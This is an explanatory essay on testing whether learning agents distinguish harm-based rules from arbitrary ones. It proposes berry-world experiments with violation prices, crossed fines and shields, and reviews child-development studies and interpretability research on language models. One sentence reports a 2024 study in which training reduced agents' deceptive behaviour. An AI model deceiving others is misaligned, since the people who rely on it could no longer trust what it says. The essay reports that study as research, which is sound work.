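In an invented example, the enforcer watches a scripted agent that will keep breaking a rule unless fined. A weak fine prevents 2 later violations, a medium one 5 and a strong one 6. The enforcer loses 1, 2 or 3 points, respectively, for imposing these fines. It also earns a flat 8 points for punishing any violation, which gives it some reason to enforce both rules. The table compares an enforcer that ignores others with one that gives their losses a weight of 0.5. The second enforcer counts half of every 6-point loss it prevents, but also half of the fine, because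 the violator loses points too.

| Fine | Ignores others, either rule | Weight of 0.5, harm rule | Weight of 0.5, arbitrary rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak (6) | **7** | 10 | **4** |
| Medium (12) | 6 | **15** | 0 |
| Strong (18) | 5 | 14 | −4 |

The selfish enforcer imposes the weak fine for both rules. The other enforcer imposes the medium fine for the harm rule and the weak fine for the arbitrary rule, although its training never linked harm to heavier fines. The test only works if the enforcer can't be a victim, since otherwise even a selfish enforcer would gain by preventing harmful violations.

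People grade sanctions by the offender's record as well as by the kind of act. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems for generations. She found that they often use graduated sanctions, which are light for a first offense and grow heavier with repetition and seriousness. An enforcer in the berry world might also learn to fine repeat offenders more, so the violators it judges should have the same record for both rules.

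### The price of a violation

Measuring the reward at which an agent breaks a rule doesn't require it to punish anyone. The *price* of a violation is the gain at which the two sides of the abstention inequality are equal, so that the agent has no reason to prefer either eating the berry or leaving it:

$$b^{*}=p\,s+w\,h.$$

Suppose the chance of a sanction is $p=0.2$, its size is $s=35$, the agent's weight on the victim's loss is $w=0.5$ and that loss is $h=10$. For the arbitrary rule $h$ is 0, so the prices are

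$$b^{*}_{A}=0.2\times 35+0.5\times 0=7$$

$$b^{*}_{H}=0.2\times 35+0.5\times 10=7+5=12.$$

If both berries offer a gain of 10 points, this agent eats the harmless one and leaves the harmful one. The 5-point gap between its prices for the two berries comes from the victim's loss. An agent that ignores victims has a price of 7 for both.

A real agent's price for breaking the taboo is the gain over an ordinary berry at which it eats the taboo berry half the time. To measure it, the experimenter offers frozen copies of the agent taboo berries of many different values, in random order. The agent must be able to see each berry's value, for instance as a number of dots, and must have learned what the dots mean from ordinary berries and practice colors. If the agent refuses even the highest offer, the experimenter knows only that its price is above that offer.

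The contrast score also works with prices if the intervention is a larger payment for breaking a rule. Suppose an ideal agent has a price of 7 points for the arbitrary rule and 12 for the harm rule. When the payment rises from 2 to 10 points, the agent goes from never breaking the arbitrary rule to always breaking it, but still keeps the harm rule, so the score is −100 percentage points. If the payment rises from 2 to 15 instead, the agent breaks both rules and the score is 0. Testing only one larger payment could easily miss the difference, so the experimenter should test a range.

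A high price shows only that an agent's restraint is strong. Someone may refuse a large sum to break a religious fast and still think that the fast binds only members of the religion.

### A harmless act with the heavier fine

Unequal fines can make an agent that ignores victims look as if it cares about them. A crossed condition helps expose this by attaching the heavy fine to the arbitrary rule and the light fine to the harm rule. The table gives the prices for fines of 10, 35 and 60 points, with the other numbers unchanged.

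| Fine for arbitrary rule | Fine for harm rule | Price of arbitrary rule, either agent | Price of harm rule, $w=0.5$ | Price of harm rule, $w=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 35 | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| 10 | 60 | 2 | 17 | 12 |
| 60 | 10 | 12 | 7 | 2 |

An agent that ignores victims but faces a 60-point fine has a price of 12 for the harm rule. An agent that cares about victims and faces a 35-point fine has the same price, so we can't distinguish the two agents by that price alone.

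In the crossed condition (last row), even the agent with $w=0.5$, which does give weight to the victim's loss, demands more to break the arbitrary rule than the harm rule. Averaging the gap between the two prices (harm rule minus arbitrary rule) over both unequal conditions reveals that weight, because the effects of the fines cancel. For this agent the gaps are 15 and −5, which average 5, the amount the victim's loss contributes. For the agent that ignores victims, they are 10 and −10, which average 0.

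The calculation assumes that fines and harm add together, but a neural network may not combine them that way. A very heavy fine might keep an agent away from a berry so completely that it never learns what else the berry does. Equal fines should therefore remain the main condition.

The crossed condition is also useful for the authority test. Once the agents have learned that the fines are gone, the prices fall to 0 for the arbitrary rule and 5 for the harm rule if $w=0.5$, so the harm rule now has the higher price. Leftover habit would probably favor the arbitrary rule, which had carried the heavier fine. If the agents still follow the harm rule for longer, habit is unlikely to be the reason.

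### Choosing between two violations

An experimenter can also force an agent to break one of the two rules. Suppose a red and a blue berry block the only two ways out of a room, and the agent has to eat one to leave. If the fines and rewards are equal, an agent that ignores victims has no reason to prefer either berry, while an agent that gives any weight to the victim's loss should eat the blue one.

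A forced choice can detect a much smaller concern for victims than a price can. With $w=0.01$, the two prices differ by only 0.1 points, which would be too small to distinguish from noise, but an ideal agent would still choose the blue berry every time. A trivial preference for a color or for the left-hand exit can produce an equally lopsided result, so the experimenter should swap the exits between trials and the colors between populations. The experimenter can measure the strength of the preference by adding a bonus to the red berry until the agent switches. With $w=0.5$ and $h=10$, it switches when the bonus passes 5 points.

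Researchers have already trained reinforcement learners on similar dilemmas. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 grid-world scenarios based on the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle about whether to sacrifice one person to save several from a runaway trolley. The agent is a robot rewarded for reaching a goal. On the way, it can pull levers to divert trolleys and, in some scenarios, push bystanders onto the track.

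The designers give each norm a "force", a number that no other norm in the set shares, and these numbers put the norms in a strict order called a morality chain. An agent's behavior gets a score between 0 and 1 on each norm, and the overall score is a weighted average. The lowest norm has a weight of 1. The weight of each higher norm is

$$w_{i-1}=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(1+\sum_{j=i}^{k}w_j\right),$$

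where $k$ is the number of norms and $\beta$ is the smallest difference in a norm's score that the designers consider significant. With $\beta=0.01$, the higher of two norms has a weight of (1 + 1)/0.01, or 200. If there were a third norm above them, its weight would be 20,200. A one-point improvement out of 100 on a higher norm therefore outweighs anything the agent could achieve on all the lower ones.

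In one scenario, five people die if the agent does nothing, three die if it pulls a lever, and one dies if it pushes that person onto the track. One norm forbids harming someone personally, here by pushing, and another requires minimizing deaths. The formula gives these overall scores for the two possible orders:

| Action | Deaths | Avoiding personal harm ranks first | Minimizing deaths ranks first |
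|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Pushing is the worst action under one order and the best under the other. The order comes entirely from the designers.

Rosen and colleagues used four rankings, such as humans before animals before robots, and compared several training methods. Agents trained on the task reward minus a penalty for violations, weighted by the ranking, did best in all 14 reported combinations of ranking and scenario. They scored between 0.786 and 0.996, compared with 0.019 to 0.520 for agents trained only on the task reward. High scores don't always reflect learning. In one scenario where the top norm forbids personally harming a human, an agent that acted at random scored 0.955, probably because it rarely pushed anyone.

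*MoralityGym* tests whether agents can follow a ranking they are given, and these results show that they do so much better under some training methods than others. It would be circular as a test of seriousness, because the training penalties and final scores use the same weights. Its four rankings also contain only norms about harm. A version that tested Turiel's distinction would add an arbitrary norm, such as a ban on stepping on certain tiles, with the same penalty as a harm norm, and place agents in situations where they must break one of the two.

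### The objection from Turiel's school

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smetana and other colleagues of Turiel argue that judgments about punishment are not a formal criterion for separating moral from conventional violations, since both kinds are punishable. They were replying to a 1993 study in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues asked people in Brazil and the United States about acts such as eating the family dog after a car had killed it. The study classified people's judgments with only two questions, one about other countries and one about whether the person should be "stopped or punished in any way". But someone might want to stop a neighbor from eating a dog merely because it offends local custom.

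Children's behavior supports this. In *The reasons young children give to peers when explaining their judgments* (2018), researchers asked pairs of three- and five-year-olds to punish rule-breakers. Some had done something immoral, such as stealing, and others had put a yellow toy in a green box instead of a yellow box. The children punished both kinds of rule-breaker, and they mostly justified punishing those who misplaced the toy by citing the rule.

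How much punishment a violation deserves is more informative than whether it deserves any, but young children are slow to distinguish violations this way. In *Developmental changes and individual differences in young children's moral judgments*, Smetana, Rote and colleagues followed 70 American children aged two and a half to four for a year. At the first interview, the children distinguished moral from conventional violations on the other criteria, but only the older ones did so when rating deserved punishment, so a test based on punishment alone would have missed the distinction in the youngest.

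Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) cite evidence that adults judge how much punishment an act deserves partly by its outcome, but do not judge its moral wrongness that way. If two drivers are equally careless and one happens to hit somebody, that driver may seem to deserve more punishment without having acted more wrongly. Similarly, an enforcer in the berry world that fines red more heavily than blue may be responding to the size of the damage.

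The objection is even stronger for learning agents. Red and blue berries are both punishable by design, so an agent's punishing both doesn't show whether it distinguishes them. The price of a violation avoids this problem because the agent doesn't have to punish anyone, but a price, like a rating, measures only the degree of seriousness.

### When seriousness is matched

The other criteria may depend on seriousness too. Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker compared moral and conventional violations that children considered equally serious. The children no longer distinguished the two kinds by whether the act depended on a rule, how obligatory the behavior was, or why they judged it as they did. If anything, they tended to judge the conventional behaviors more obligatory. Shoemaker's *Psychopathy, Responsibility, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2011) used this result to question what tests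 of psychopathic offenders show, because some of those tests rely heavily on seriousness.

If Fitton and Dowker are right, children in the earlier studies may have treated hitting as independent of authority because it seemed worse than wearing pajamas, rather than because it is a different kind of violation. However, their result comes from a 2002 conference paper, which is weak evidence against a finding that many published studies share. The studies of pajamas and stolen pencils that Stich cites are also evidence against their explanation, because the conventional violation seemed more serious in those studies. *Variation in seriousness of transgressions and children's moral and conventional concepts* (Tisak and Turiel, 1988) had already examined violations that differed in seriousness.

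The berry world could test the same idea in learning agents. The experimenter would adjust the fines until the two rules had equal prices, then repeat the tests of authority and generality. For the agent with $w=0.5$, a fine of 60 for the arbitrary rule and 35 for the harm rule makes both prices 12. If seriousness is all that matters, the agent should then treat the two rules alike. But the equal prices have different sources, so after the agent learns that the fines have ended, its price should fall to 0 for the arbitrary rule and 5 for the harm rule. For any payment between 0 and 5 points, it would break only the arbitrary rule. A real network might not follow these predictions exactly, so the experiment is worth running.

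Seriousness also varies with the circumstances that the other tests change. In a 2015 study of seven societies, Daniel Fessler, Clark Barrett and colleagues found that people judged harmful acts less bad when the acts had happened long ago or far away. Similarly, an agent moved to an unfamiliar group might still follow a rule against harm but set a lower price on breaking it. Experimenters should therefore measure prices in the group where the agent learned the rules, and again after a move.

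If an agent required a larger bribe to break the harm rule than the conventional rule when both carried the same fine, that would be good evidence that it responds to its victim's loss, and the size of the difference would show how strongly. But this difference should not decide whether the agent treats the harm rule as moral. An agent that required the larger bribe would still fail Turiel's test if it dropped both rules as soon as an authority permitted violations. An agent that followed the harm rule in every group, but not the conventional rule, would pass even if a modest bribe could make it break the harm rule.

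## Harm as the reason: changing the harm while the rule stays the same

A learning agent can't answer Turiel's last question, why an act is wrong, but an experimenter can find out what the agent's avoidance of the act depends on. This test changes the harm while keeping the rule and the fines, unlike the tests of authority and generality, which kept the harm and changed the rule or the group. If an agent leaves red berries alone because eating one makes somebody else lose 6 points, it should become more likely to eat them once doing so harms nobody. If it leaves them alone only because of the patrol, removing the harm should make no difference.

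### Three changes to the berry world

The designs in this part are proposals. Their main difficulty is that fines can hide any effect of the harm. The expected fine of about 5.7 points far exceeds the 2 extra points that a taboo berry earns, so a competent agent avoids red berries whether or not they hurt anyone. The experimenter therefore has to measure how many extra points a berry must earn before the agent will eat it. If the agent gives the victim's loss of 6 points a weight of 0.5, this threshold is about 5.7 + 0.5 × 6 = 8.7 points for a red berry and 5.7 for a harmless blue one.

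One change is to shield the victims. An agent wearing a gray shield loses nothing when somebody eats a red berry, and no square appears, because the square marks a loss. The patrol fines the eater as usual. Before the test, agents learn what shields do from wearing them and from practice colors. Shields must never affect the fines during this training, or agents could learn to treat a shield as permission. Hardecker and colleagues similarly made the puppet's mistake harmless by letting children take the marbles back out of the box.

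Another change keeps the visible sign of harm but removes the loss. A striped shield protects its wearer completely, but the square still appears when somebody eats a red berry. An agent that dislikes squares only because they have accompanied its own losses will keep avoiding red berries when the victims wear striped shields.

The experimenter can also introduce a harmful act that nobody has ever punished. Two new metal plates appear on the map, and stepping on either earns an agent slightly more than an ordinary berry. One plate takes 6 points from a random agent and shows a square, while the other takes nothing and shows a circle. Before the test, the learner watches scripted agents step on both plates and is sometimes the victim itself. Because the plates are new, the learner can't have learned a habit of avoiding them during training. It could have learned to avoid the yellow berries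 by their color, since they were also harmful and unpunished but were there throughout training.

The table shows how many points each of three ideal agents would give up to avoid the squares. The agent that tracks squares would give up as many as the agent that tracks harm would give up to avoid a 6-point loss to someone else.

| | Tracks sanctions | Tracks squares | Tracks harm |
|---|---|---|---|
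| Red berry, no shields | 5.7 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Red berry, gray shields (no loss, no square) | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Red berry, striped shields (square but no loss) | 5.7 | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| Harmful plate, never punished | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Gray shields and the new plate distinguish the agent that tracks sanctions from the other two agents. Only striped shields distinguish an aversion to squares from a response to the loss. The price of blue berries should stay at 5.7 throughout. If it also falls when the shields appear, the shields have changed something besides the harm.

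The expected contrast score is positive here because only the harm rule should weaken. Suppose taboo berries are worth 7 points more than ordinary ones. Without shields, the agent that tracks harm eats every blue berry and no red ones. With gray or striped shields, it eats both, so its score is +100 percentage points. The agent that tracks sanctions eats both colors with or without shields and scores 0.

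The square does not help an agent predict fines, because yellow berries also produce a square but bring no fine. If every act that produced a square had also brought a fine, an agent that acted only to avoid fines might have avoided the harmful plate too.

### Devaluation experiments with rats

Psychologists use similar logic to find out why a rat presses a lever. In *outcome devaluation*, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson studied in the early 1980s, a rat first learns to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenter then takes the lever away and makes the rat ill after it eats the pellets, until it no longer wants them. When the experimenter returns the lever, pressing it delivers nothing, so the rat can't learn during the test that pressing produces pellets it no longer wants. If it presses less than rats that still like the pellets, its pressing depended on the pellets'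 value. If it presses just as much, the pressing has become a habit, which is more likely after long training.

In the berry world, eating a red berry corresponds to pressing the lever, and the victim's loss corresponds to the pellet. The experimenter changes the loss, then tests whether the agent's behavior changes before it can learn from eating red berries under the new conditions.

Many reinforcement learners would fail a strict version of this test even if their reward included the victim's loss. They are *model-free*, meaning they learn which actions have led to reward but don't predict what each action will bring about. The agents Köster and colleagues trained are model-free. Each agent's network uses what the agent sees and remembers to compute a probability for each action and a single estimate of future reward. Neither output needs to contain a prediction about another agent's losses.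 If such an agent learned to avoid red berries because they hurt others, it would keep avoiding them after the harm had gone, much like the overtrained rat. Failing the test therefore would not show that harm had played no part in its learning.

Practice with shields avoids this problem, because a model-free agent can learn from the practice colors that a berry is worth eating when the others wear shields. The experimenter can make the test stricter by letting the agent wear a shield in training but never see one on anybody else. When it first meets shielded neighbors, it has to combine what it learned separately about red berries taking points from others and shields stopping such losses. It also has to apply to others what it learned about itself.

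Turiel thought that children do something like this. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he describes a child who sees one child hit another. She connects the victim's pain with pain she has felt herself, then compares what happened with what would have happened without the blow. An agent that passed the stricter test would have taken the first of these two steps, at least for losses of reward.

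### Harm as the agent estimates it

An agent can respond only to the harm it expects. The price formula should therefore contain the agent's estimate of the victim's loss, $\hat h$, in place of the true loss:

$$b^{*}=p\,s+w\,\hat h.$$

If the agent's estimate of the losses is wrong, an experimenter who knows only the true losses may misread its behavior. Turiel's school had a long argument with Richard Shweder about the same problem in people.

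Shweder and colleagues' 1987 study, which also asked about seriousness, compared moral judgments in Bhubaneswar, an orthodox Hindu temple town in India, with those in Hyde Park, a university neighborhood of Chicago. According to a later printing of the report, *Culture and moral development* (Shweder, 2012), the participants were adults and children aged five to thirteen, from Brahman and "Untouchable" families in India and Jewish and Christian families in the United States. Both groups thought it morally wrong for a man to kick a sleeping dog. The Americans saw nothing wrong with a son having a haircut and eating chicken the day after his father's death, or with a widow eating fish two or three times a week. The Indian participants thought both were serious violations, and their answers followed the moral pattern. Shweder and colleagues concluded that morality in Bhubaneswar covers many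 acts that harm nobody and violate no one's rights, and that hardly any rules there count as conventions.

Turiel, Killen and Charles Helwig replied in the same book, *The Emergence of Morality in Young Children*, arguing that the Indian participants did see victims. Shweder himself had reported the belief that a father's soul will not receive salvation if his son eats chicken so soon after the death. People also believed that fish is a "hot" food that stimulates sexual appetite, so a widow who eats it might have sex, which would offend her husband's spirit and cause great suffering. On this reading, the two groups agreed that hurting others is wrong but disagreed about what hurts them.

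The two explanations predict different results when the harm is removed. Fieldwork by Madden in 1992 comes close to testing this. *When sentimental rules collide* (Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman, 2011) reports that Madden asked Hindu priests to suppose that the deeds of the living do not affect the souls of the dead. The priests who accepted this supposition tended to say that the acts would no longer be wrong, which supports Turiel. But some priests may have refused it because they thought the acts wrong in any case, so those who accepted it may not be typical.

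A learner that attributes a delayed loss to the wrong act is in a comparable position. Suppose that a red berry takes 6 points from the victim after 100 steps, the delay that kept Köster and colleagues' agents from identifying the poison, and that agents often finish a patch of red berries and move on to a blue patch nearby. Squares will then tend to appear while agents are eating blue berries. An agent with $w=0.5$ might conclude that blue berries take 6 points from others and that red ones take none. Its price would be 8.7 for blue and 5.7 for red. Judged by the true losses, the agent seems to treat the arbitrary rule as moral and the harm rule as a convention, even though it is protecting others as well as it can given its own estimates.

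Gray shields can reveal this mistake. If an agent avoids blue berries because it thinks they hurt someone, their price should fall to 5.7 when everyone else wears a shield. If it avoids them for another reason, such as leftover habit, the price should stay at 8.7. The experimenter should therefore test both rules with shields, including the one that harms nobody when broken. Madden did the same with the priests in imagination.

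The comparison with the priests is limited. People learn beliefs about the souls of the dead from one another and cannot check them by observation, whereas the agent worked out its wrong estimate alone and could correct it with enough varied experience.

People can also mistake a rule that prevents harm for a convention. Köster and colleagues mention a custom among some Latin American groups of adding a handful of ash when cooking maize. Ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a disease that can be fatal, but the people who add it can generally explain the custom only as a tradition. Leaving out the ash could seriously harm a family, yet someone who knew the custom only as a tradition might well describe it in an interview as a convention.

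### Disgust, and whether anyone was affected

Turiel's reply to Shweder assumes that people condemn these acts because they see harm in them. In *Norms with feeling* (2002), the philosopher Shaun Nichols argued that strong feeling explains the moral pattern instead. He proposed that people learn rules of all kinds from others, and that a rule produces the moral pattern of answers if the act it forbids also upsets them. Hitting upsets people because the victim suffers. If Nichols is right, rules against disgusting acts should produce the same pattern even when nobody suffers.

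He tested this with a story about Bill, who spits into his glass of water at a dinner party and then drinks from it. Participants also heard that the hosts had said beforehand that anyone could spit in their food or drink. Participants judged Bill's spitting more like hitting than like wearing pajamas to school, although they gave disgust as the reason. In a second experiment, participants filled out a questionnaire about how easily things disgust them. Those who were less easily disgusted were more likely to say that the hosts' permission made the spitting acceptable, and they rated the violations as less serious.

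Edward Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron (2009) pointed out that Nichols had never asked whether the spitting affected anyone. When they repeated the experiment with that question added, 71 percent of participants said that it negatively affected the other guests. Those who thought so were more likely to say that Bill should not spit even with permission. They also suspected that answering questions about spitting had influenced people's answers on the disgust questionnaire, so they gave the questionnaire two weeks before the stories. Only ratings of harm, and no longer disgust sensitivity, then predicted whether participants thought the act would be wrong without a rule against it or in a country that accepted it.

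Later experiments by the same group also suggested that harm explains people's judgments better than feeling does. In 2011, Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman wrote dilemmas in which a brother could save his sister from paralysis or execution only by breaking the taboo on incest. If the strongest feeling decides such cases, people who feel much disgust and little sympathy should tell him to refuse. Across three studies, the best predictor of people's answers was how they compared the bad consequences of the two choices, not how strong their emotions were.

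Asking people whether an act affected anyone also has a weakness, because they may decide that the act is wrong first and find a victim afterward. Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla found that people presumed harm to others in taboo violations even when the description said the acts were harmless and involved nobody else. In two of their three experiments, participants who had to do a second mental task at the same time were just as angry about the violations as the others, but did not presume symbolic harm. The anger evidently did not depend on that harm, and Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla conclude that people presumed it afterward to justify their anger. Some of the 71 percent may also have judged the act wrong before finding a victim. Royzman, Leeman and Baron showed that perceived harm goes together with the moral pattern, but not whether it causes the pattern.

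With learning agents, the experimenter can change the harm directly instead of relying on reports of it. An agent that avoids squares whether or not anyone loses points is the closest counterpart of Nichols's disgusted diner. Striped shields distinguish this agent from one that responds to the loss.

The dinner party also shows that "harm" is ambiguous. Spitting bothers the other guests partly because they grew up with rules about table manners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2014 paper in which Royzman and other colleagues separate harms that depend on an existing custom, and could vanish if people agreed to change it, from harms an act causes under any custom. The berry world contains only the second kind, since a red berry takes 6 points whatever the patrol forbids. An experimenter could add the first kind by making onlookers lose a point when they see someone eat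 a blue berry, but only while blue is taboo. Lifting the rule would then remove the harm, so even an agent that cared about others would treat the rule as a convention.

### The circularity problem

All these tests face a problem that comes from the agents' rewards. An agent that learns only from its own reward has no reason to avoid harm that nobody punishes. It will step on the harmful plate, and one can predict this without running the experiment. A designer can change the result by adding the other agents' rewards to its own:

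$$r_i'=r_i+w\sum_{j\neq i}r_j.$$

With $w=0.5$, a yellow berry gives the agent 2 points more than an ordinary berry but subtracts half of the victim's 6-point loss, leaving the agent 1 point worse off, so it learns to avoid yellow berries. But the designer has put the victim's loss into the reward function, so we learn little from the agent's restraint about how a distinction between moral and conventional rules could arise.

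Researchers have built many agents of this sort to study cooperation. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Edward Hughes and colleagues penalized agents for earning much more or much less than their neighbors, which helped groups cooperate where selfish learners had failed. In the proposed experiments, such agents are useful mainly for checking that the tests work.

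The objection is weaker than it appears because choosing the reward does not determine which policy the agent learns. An agent with $w=0.5$ might learn to avoid squares, particular colors or the losses themselves, and all three strategies earn the same reward in training. The reward formula therefore does not determine how the agent will treat striped shields or a new plate.

The experimenter can use this to make the result less circular. During training, the designer includes in the agent's reward the losses that its berries cause to others, but never the losses from the plate. Stepping on the plate therefore always earns reward, and an agent that learned nothing general would do it. If the agent avoids the harmful plate at its first opportunity but steps on the harmless one, it has extended its concern to a kind of harm that its reward never covered. Only the first few choices count, because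 further training will teach the agent that stepping on the harmful plate earns reward too.

The same question arises about children. In Turiel's account, a child works out that hitting is wrong by preferring the outcome in which the victim is unhurt and concluding that people ought not to hit each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this doesn't explain why she has that preference, and that the conclusion doesn't follow from the preference alone. Royzman, Leeman and Baron suggest that evolution supplied what is missing, in the form of something like Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not harm a human. They think it automatically gives a special status to learned rules about effects on other people. If they are right, something like $w$ is built into people as well. Turiel's finding that children distinguish the two kinds of rule would still stand, but the explanation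 of how they come to do so would change.

One suggestion for getting agents to develop concern for victims, without designers building it in, is to let every agent sometimes be a victim, as in the berry world. This teaches an agent what a loss is like for itself, but gives it no reason to spare others, because its own restraint doesn't make it less likely to be the next victim. The results of Köster and colleagues are not encouraging either. All of their agents could be hit by a beam without having broken a taboo. Yet they stopped firing at unmarked neighbors fastest in the condition without taboos, where no shot was ever rewarded, which suggests that they were saving their own points. Some populations with a taboo only on the poison later went back to firing at unmarked agents often, although their members had been hit many times themselves.

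Repeated encounters do supply a reason. Suppose that eating a red berry gains an agent 2 points, that the victim can recognize it, and that the victim takes 6 points from it if they meet again. With a discount of 0.9 for the delay, restraint pays if the chance $q$ of another meeting satisfies

$$q\times 0.9\times 6>2,$$

that is, if $q$ is above about 0.37. Learning agents can reach arrangements of this kind. In 2017, Jakob Foerster and colleagues trained agents that took into account how their own moves would change what the other player learned. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by cheating a cooperative partner, these agents learned to cooperate and to answer cheating with cheating, while ordinary learners mostly cheated.

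A victim who retaliates is enforcing a sanction, so an agent that spares others to avoid retaliation is still avoiding a penalty. The experimenter can check for this by giving the agent victims who can't recognize it or whom it will never meet again. If it spares them too, it may have a real concern for victims or only a habit from earlier meetings, and the tests with shields can help decide which.

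A third possibility is that agents learn to predict one another's rewards, which an agent that competes with its neighbors has good reason to do. The predictions would give it an accurate $\hat h$, but it could use them just as well to hurt a rival as to spare one. Concern might still arise by accident if the same parts of the agent's network predicted both its own losses and other agents' losses, since an aversion learned from its own losses could then spread to theirs. Marc Carauleanu and colleagues reported in 2024 that agents behaved less deceptively after training that made their internal representations of themselves and of others more alike. But the researchers added a training objective to produce that similarity, so a designer again made the decision, this time about the network rather than the reward.

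In 2018, Jane Wang, Edward Hughes and colleagues took a less direct approach, using evolutionary selection to adjust part of the agents' rewards while each agent learned from those rewards during its lifetime. Cooperation evolved under some forms of selection, including one that selected the shared part of the reward by how well whole groups did. The researchers chose what selection would favor but did not set $w$ by hand. Agents evolved this way would be better subjects for the harm tests than agents with a hand-written concern for others, but nobody appears to have given them a harmless taboo for comparison.

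### What inspecting the network adds

Researchers can also look inside a network to see what its judgments depend on. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) did this with 14 open-weight language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. The models learned from text rather than berries, but the study addresses the same question of whether a network handles moral matters separately from other norms.

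The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a word or two, so that one version is better than the other. In a moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. In an etiquette pair, a guest greets or avoids the host of a party. Other pairs concerned prudence, taste or the quality of evidence, or described good and bad situations in which nobody's conduct is at issue. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227. They gave each model a phrase followed by "is morally" or just "is". They measured the model's judgment as the probability that the next word was one of 14 positive words, such as "right", minus the probability that it was one of 14 negative words, such as "wrong".

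To find the parts responsible, Liga and colleagues ran a model on the worse phrase while copying in the output of one *attention head* from its run on the better phrase. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier words to later ones. The change in the judgment is that head's effect on the pair. Because some pairs produce larger effects in almost every head, the researchers divided each effect by the total over all heads:

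$$\text{share}_{ih}=\frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'}|e_{ih'}|},$$

where $e_{ih}$ is the effect of head $h$ on pair $i$. They had already picked out, in each model, the ten heads that most distinguished an earlier set of moral pairs from neutral ones. If these heads were specifically moral, they should have a larger share on moral pairs than on pairs about etiquette, prudence, taste or evidence.

The models appear to use largely the same mechanism to judge a cruel act and a rude one. When the prompt contained the word "morally", the ten heads' share on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on the other normative pairs (97.5 percent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). With "morally" in the prompt, disabling the ten heads removed a median of 23 percent of a model's preference for the better phrase on moral pairs and 28 percent on the others.

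Yet the models could distinguish the two. When a phrase ended in "is a matter of", each model named the same standard as the human raters 81 to 92 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing among the five standards. In the eight smaller models, Liga and colleagues also found a direction in the network's internal state that carries this information. Removing it weakened moral judgments by 2 to 11 percent in seven of the eight, and weakened the other judgments less or not at all. A network can therefore represent the kind of norm involved while making little use of that information in its verdict.

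Liga and colleagues examined *features*, patterns that a second network extracts from a model's internal state. The features that separated moral from neutral prompts responded mostly to the word "morally" at the end. When a descriptive phrase, such as one about a harvest after steady rain, ended in "morally", these features were 70 to 99 percent as active as they were for a moral phrase. Without that word, they were barely active. They resemble an agent that avoids squares whether or not anyone loses points, because both respond to a surface cue.

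Liga and colleagues also ran a test similar to the harm tests, using 23 "twins", pairs of examples that differ only in who bears the consequence, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, the models judged harm to others significantly more strongly than the same harm to oneself, and no combination showed the reverse. A classifier trained on the models' internal states for the main pairs picked out the moral twin 90 percent of the time. But when the researchers disabled neurons that had seemed specific to moral pairs in four of the models, judgments of both twins weakened by similar amounts, so those neurons apparently respond to harm regardless of who suffers it. In the berry world, components like these would not distinguish a harm rule from a prudential one.

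Language models learned to weigh harm to others by training on text from people who already did so, which is another version of the circularity problem. The study also measured how models complete sentences rather than how they act. But its methods would suit a small reinforcement learner, whose behavior the experimenter can compare with the results.

The experimenter could first train a classifier to read from the agent's internal state whether the berry in front of it would hurt someone. Success would reveal little about why the agent holds back, because even a selfish agent would probably represent which berries produce squares if it were also trained, as Köster and colleagues' agents were, to predict what it would observe next. A more informative test is to remove that information from the internal state and measure prices again. If the price of a red berry falls from 8.7 toward 5.7 while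 the price of a blue one doesn't change, the agent's restraint depended on what it had learned about the harm. If neither price changes, either the agent didn't use the information or it has another copy that the classifier missed.

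## Which criteria cannot be tested without language

Some of Turiel's questions can be converted more fully than others into tests that use an agent's choices instead of a child's answers. In the table, a question has a *full* counterpart if the experimenter can create the situation exactly as the question describes it, so that the only difference is that the agent acts instead of giving a verdict. A *partial* counterpart covers only part of the question, or depends on a signal whose meaning the agent must first learn.

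| What the interviewer asks | What an agent could do instead | What goes missing | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it OK? | Avoid the act, or punish others for it | Whether the act seems wrong or only costly | Partial |
| Would it be OK if the teacher didn't see? | Keep avoiding it after the patrol leaves | Only the verdict | Full |
| Would it be OK if the teachers allowed it? | Keep avoiding it under a permission signal | The difference between permission and an end to fines | Partial |
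| Would it be all right to change the rule? | Leave alone a lever that abolishes the rule | Whether the agent objects to the change or expects to lose by it | Partial |
| Would it be OK in another country? | Keep avoiding it in a new group | Only the verdict, for the agent's own acts | Full |
| Would it have been OK when your grandparents were children? | Nothing | The whole question | Missing |
| How bad is it? | Demand a higher price, or impose a heavier fine | The difference between worse and more costly | Partial |
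| Why is it wrong? | Nothing | The reason | Missing |

Smetana, Jambon and colleagues (2012), in *Reciprocal Associations Between Young Children's Developing Moral Judgments and Theory of Mind*, used the question about a teacher who didn't see to test authority independence in 70 American children, most of them aged two and a half to four. This question can be turned almost directly into a test without language, since the experimenter only has to remove the patrol. The same children were also asked to imagine that all the teachers had got together and said that kids could do it. Testing an agent on this second question requires something like the permission panel, but the agent may learn from the panel only that the fines have stopped.

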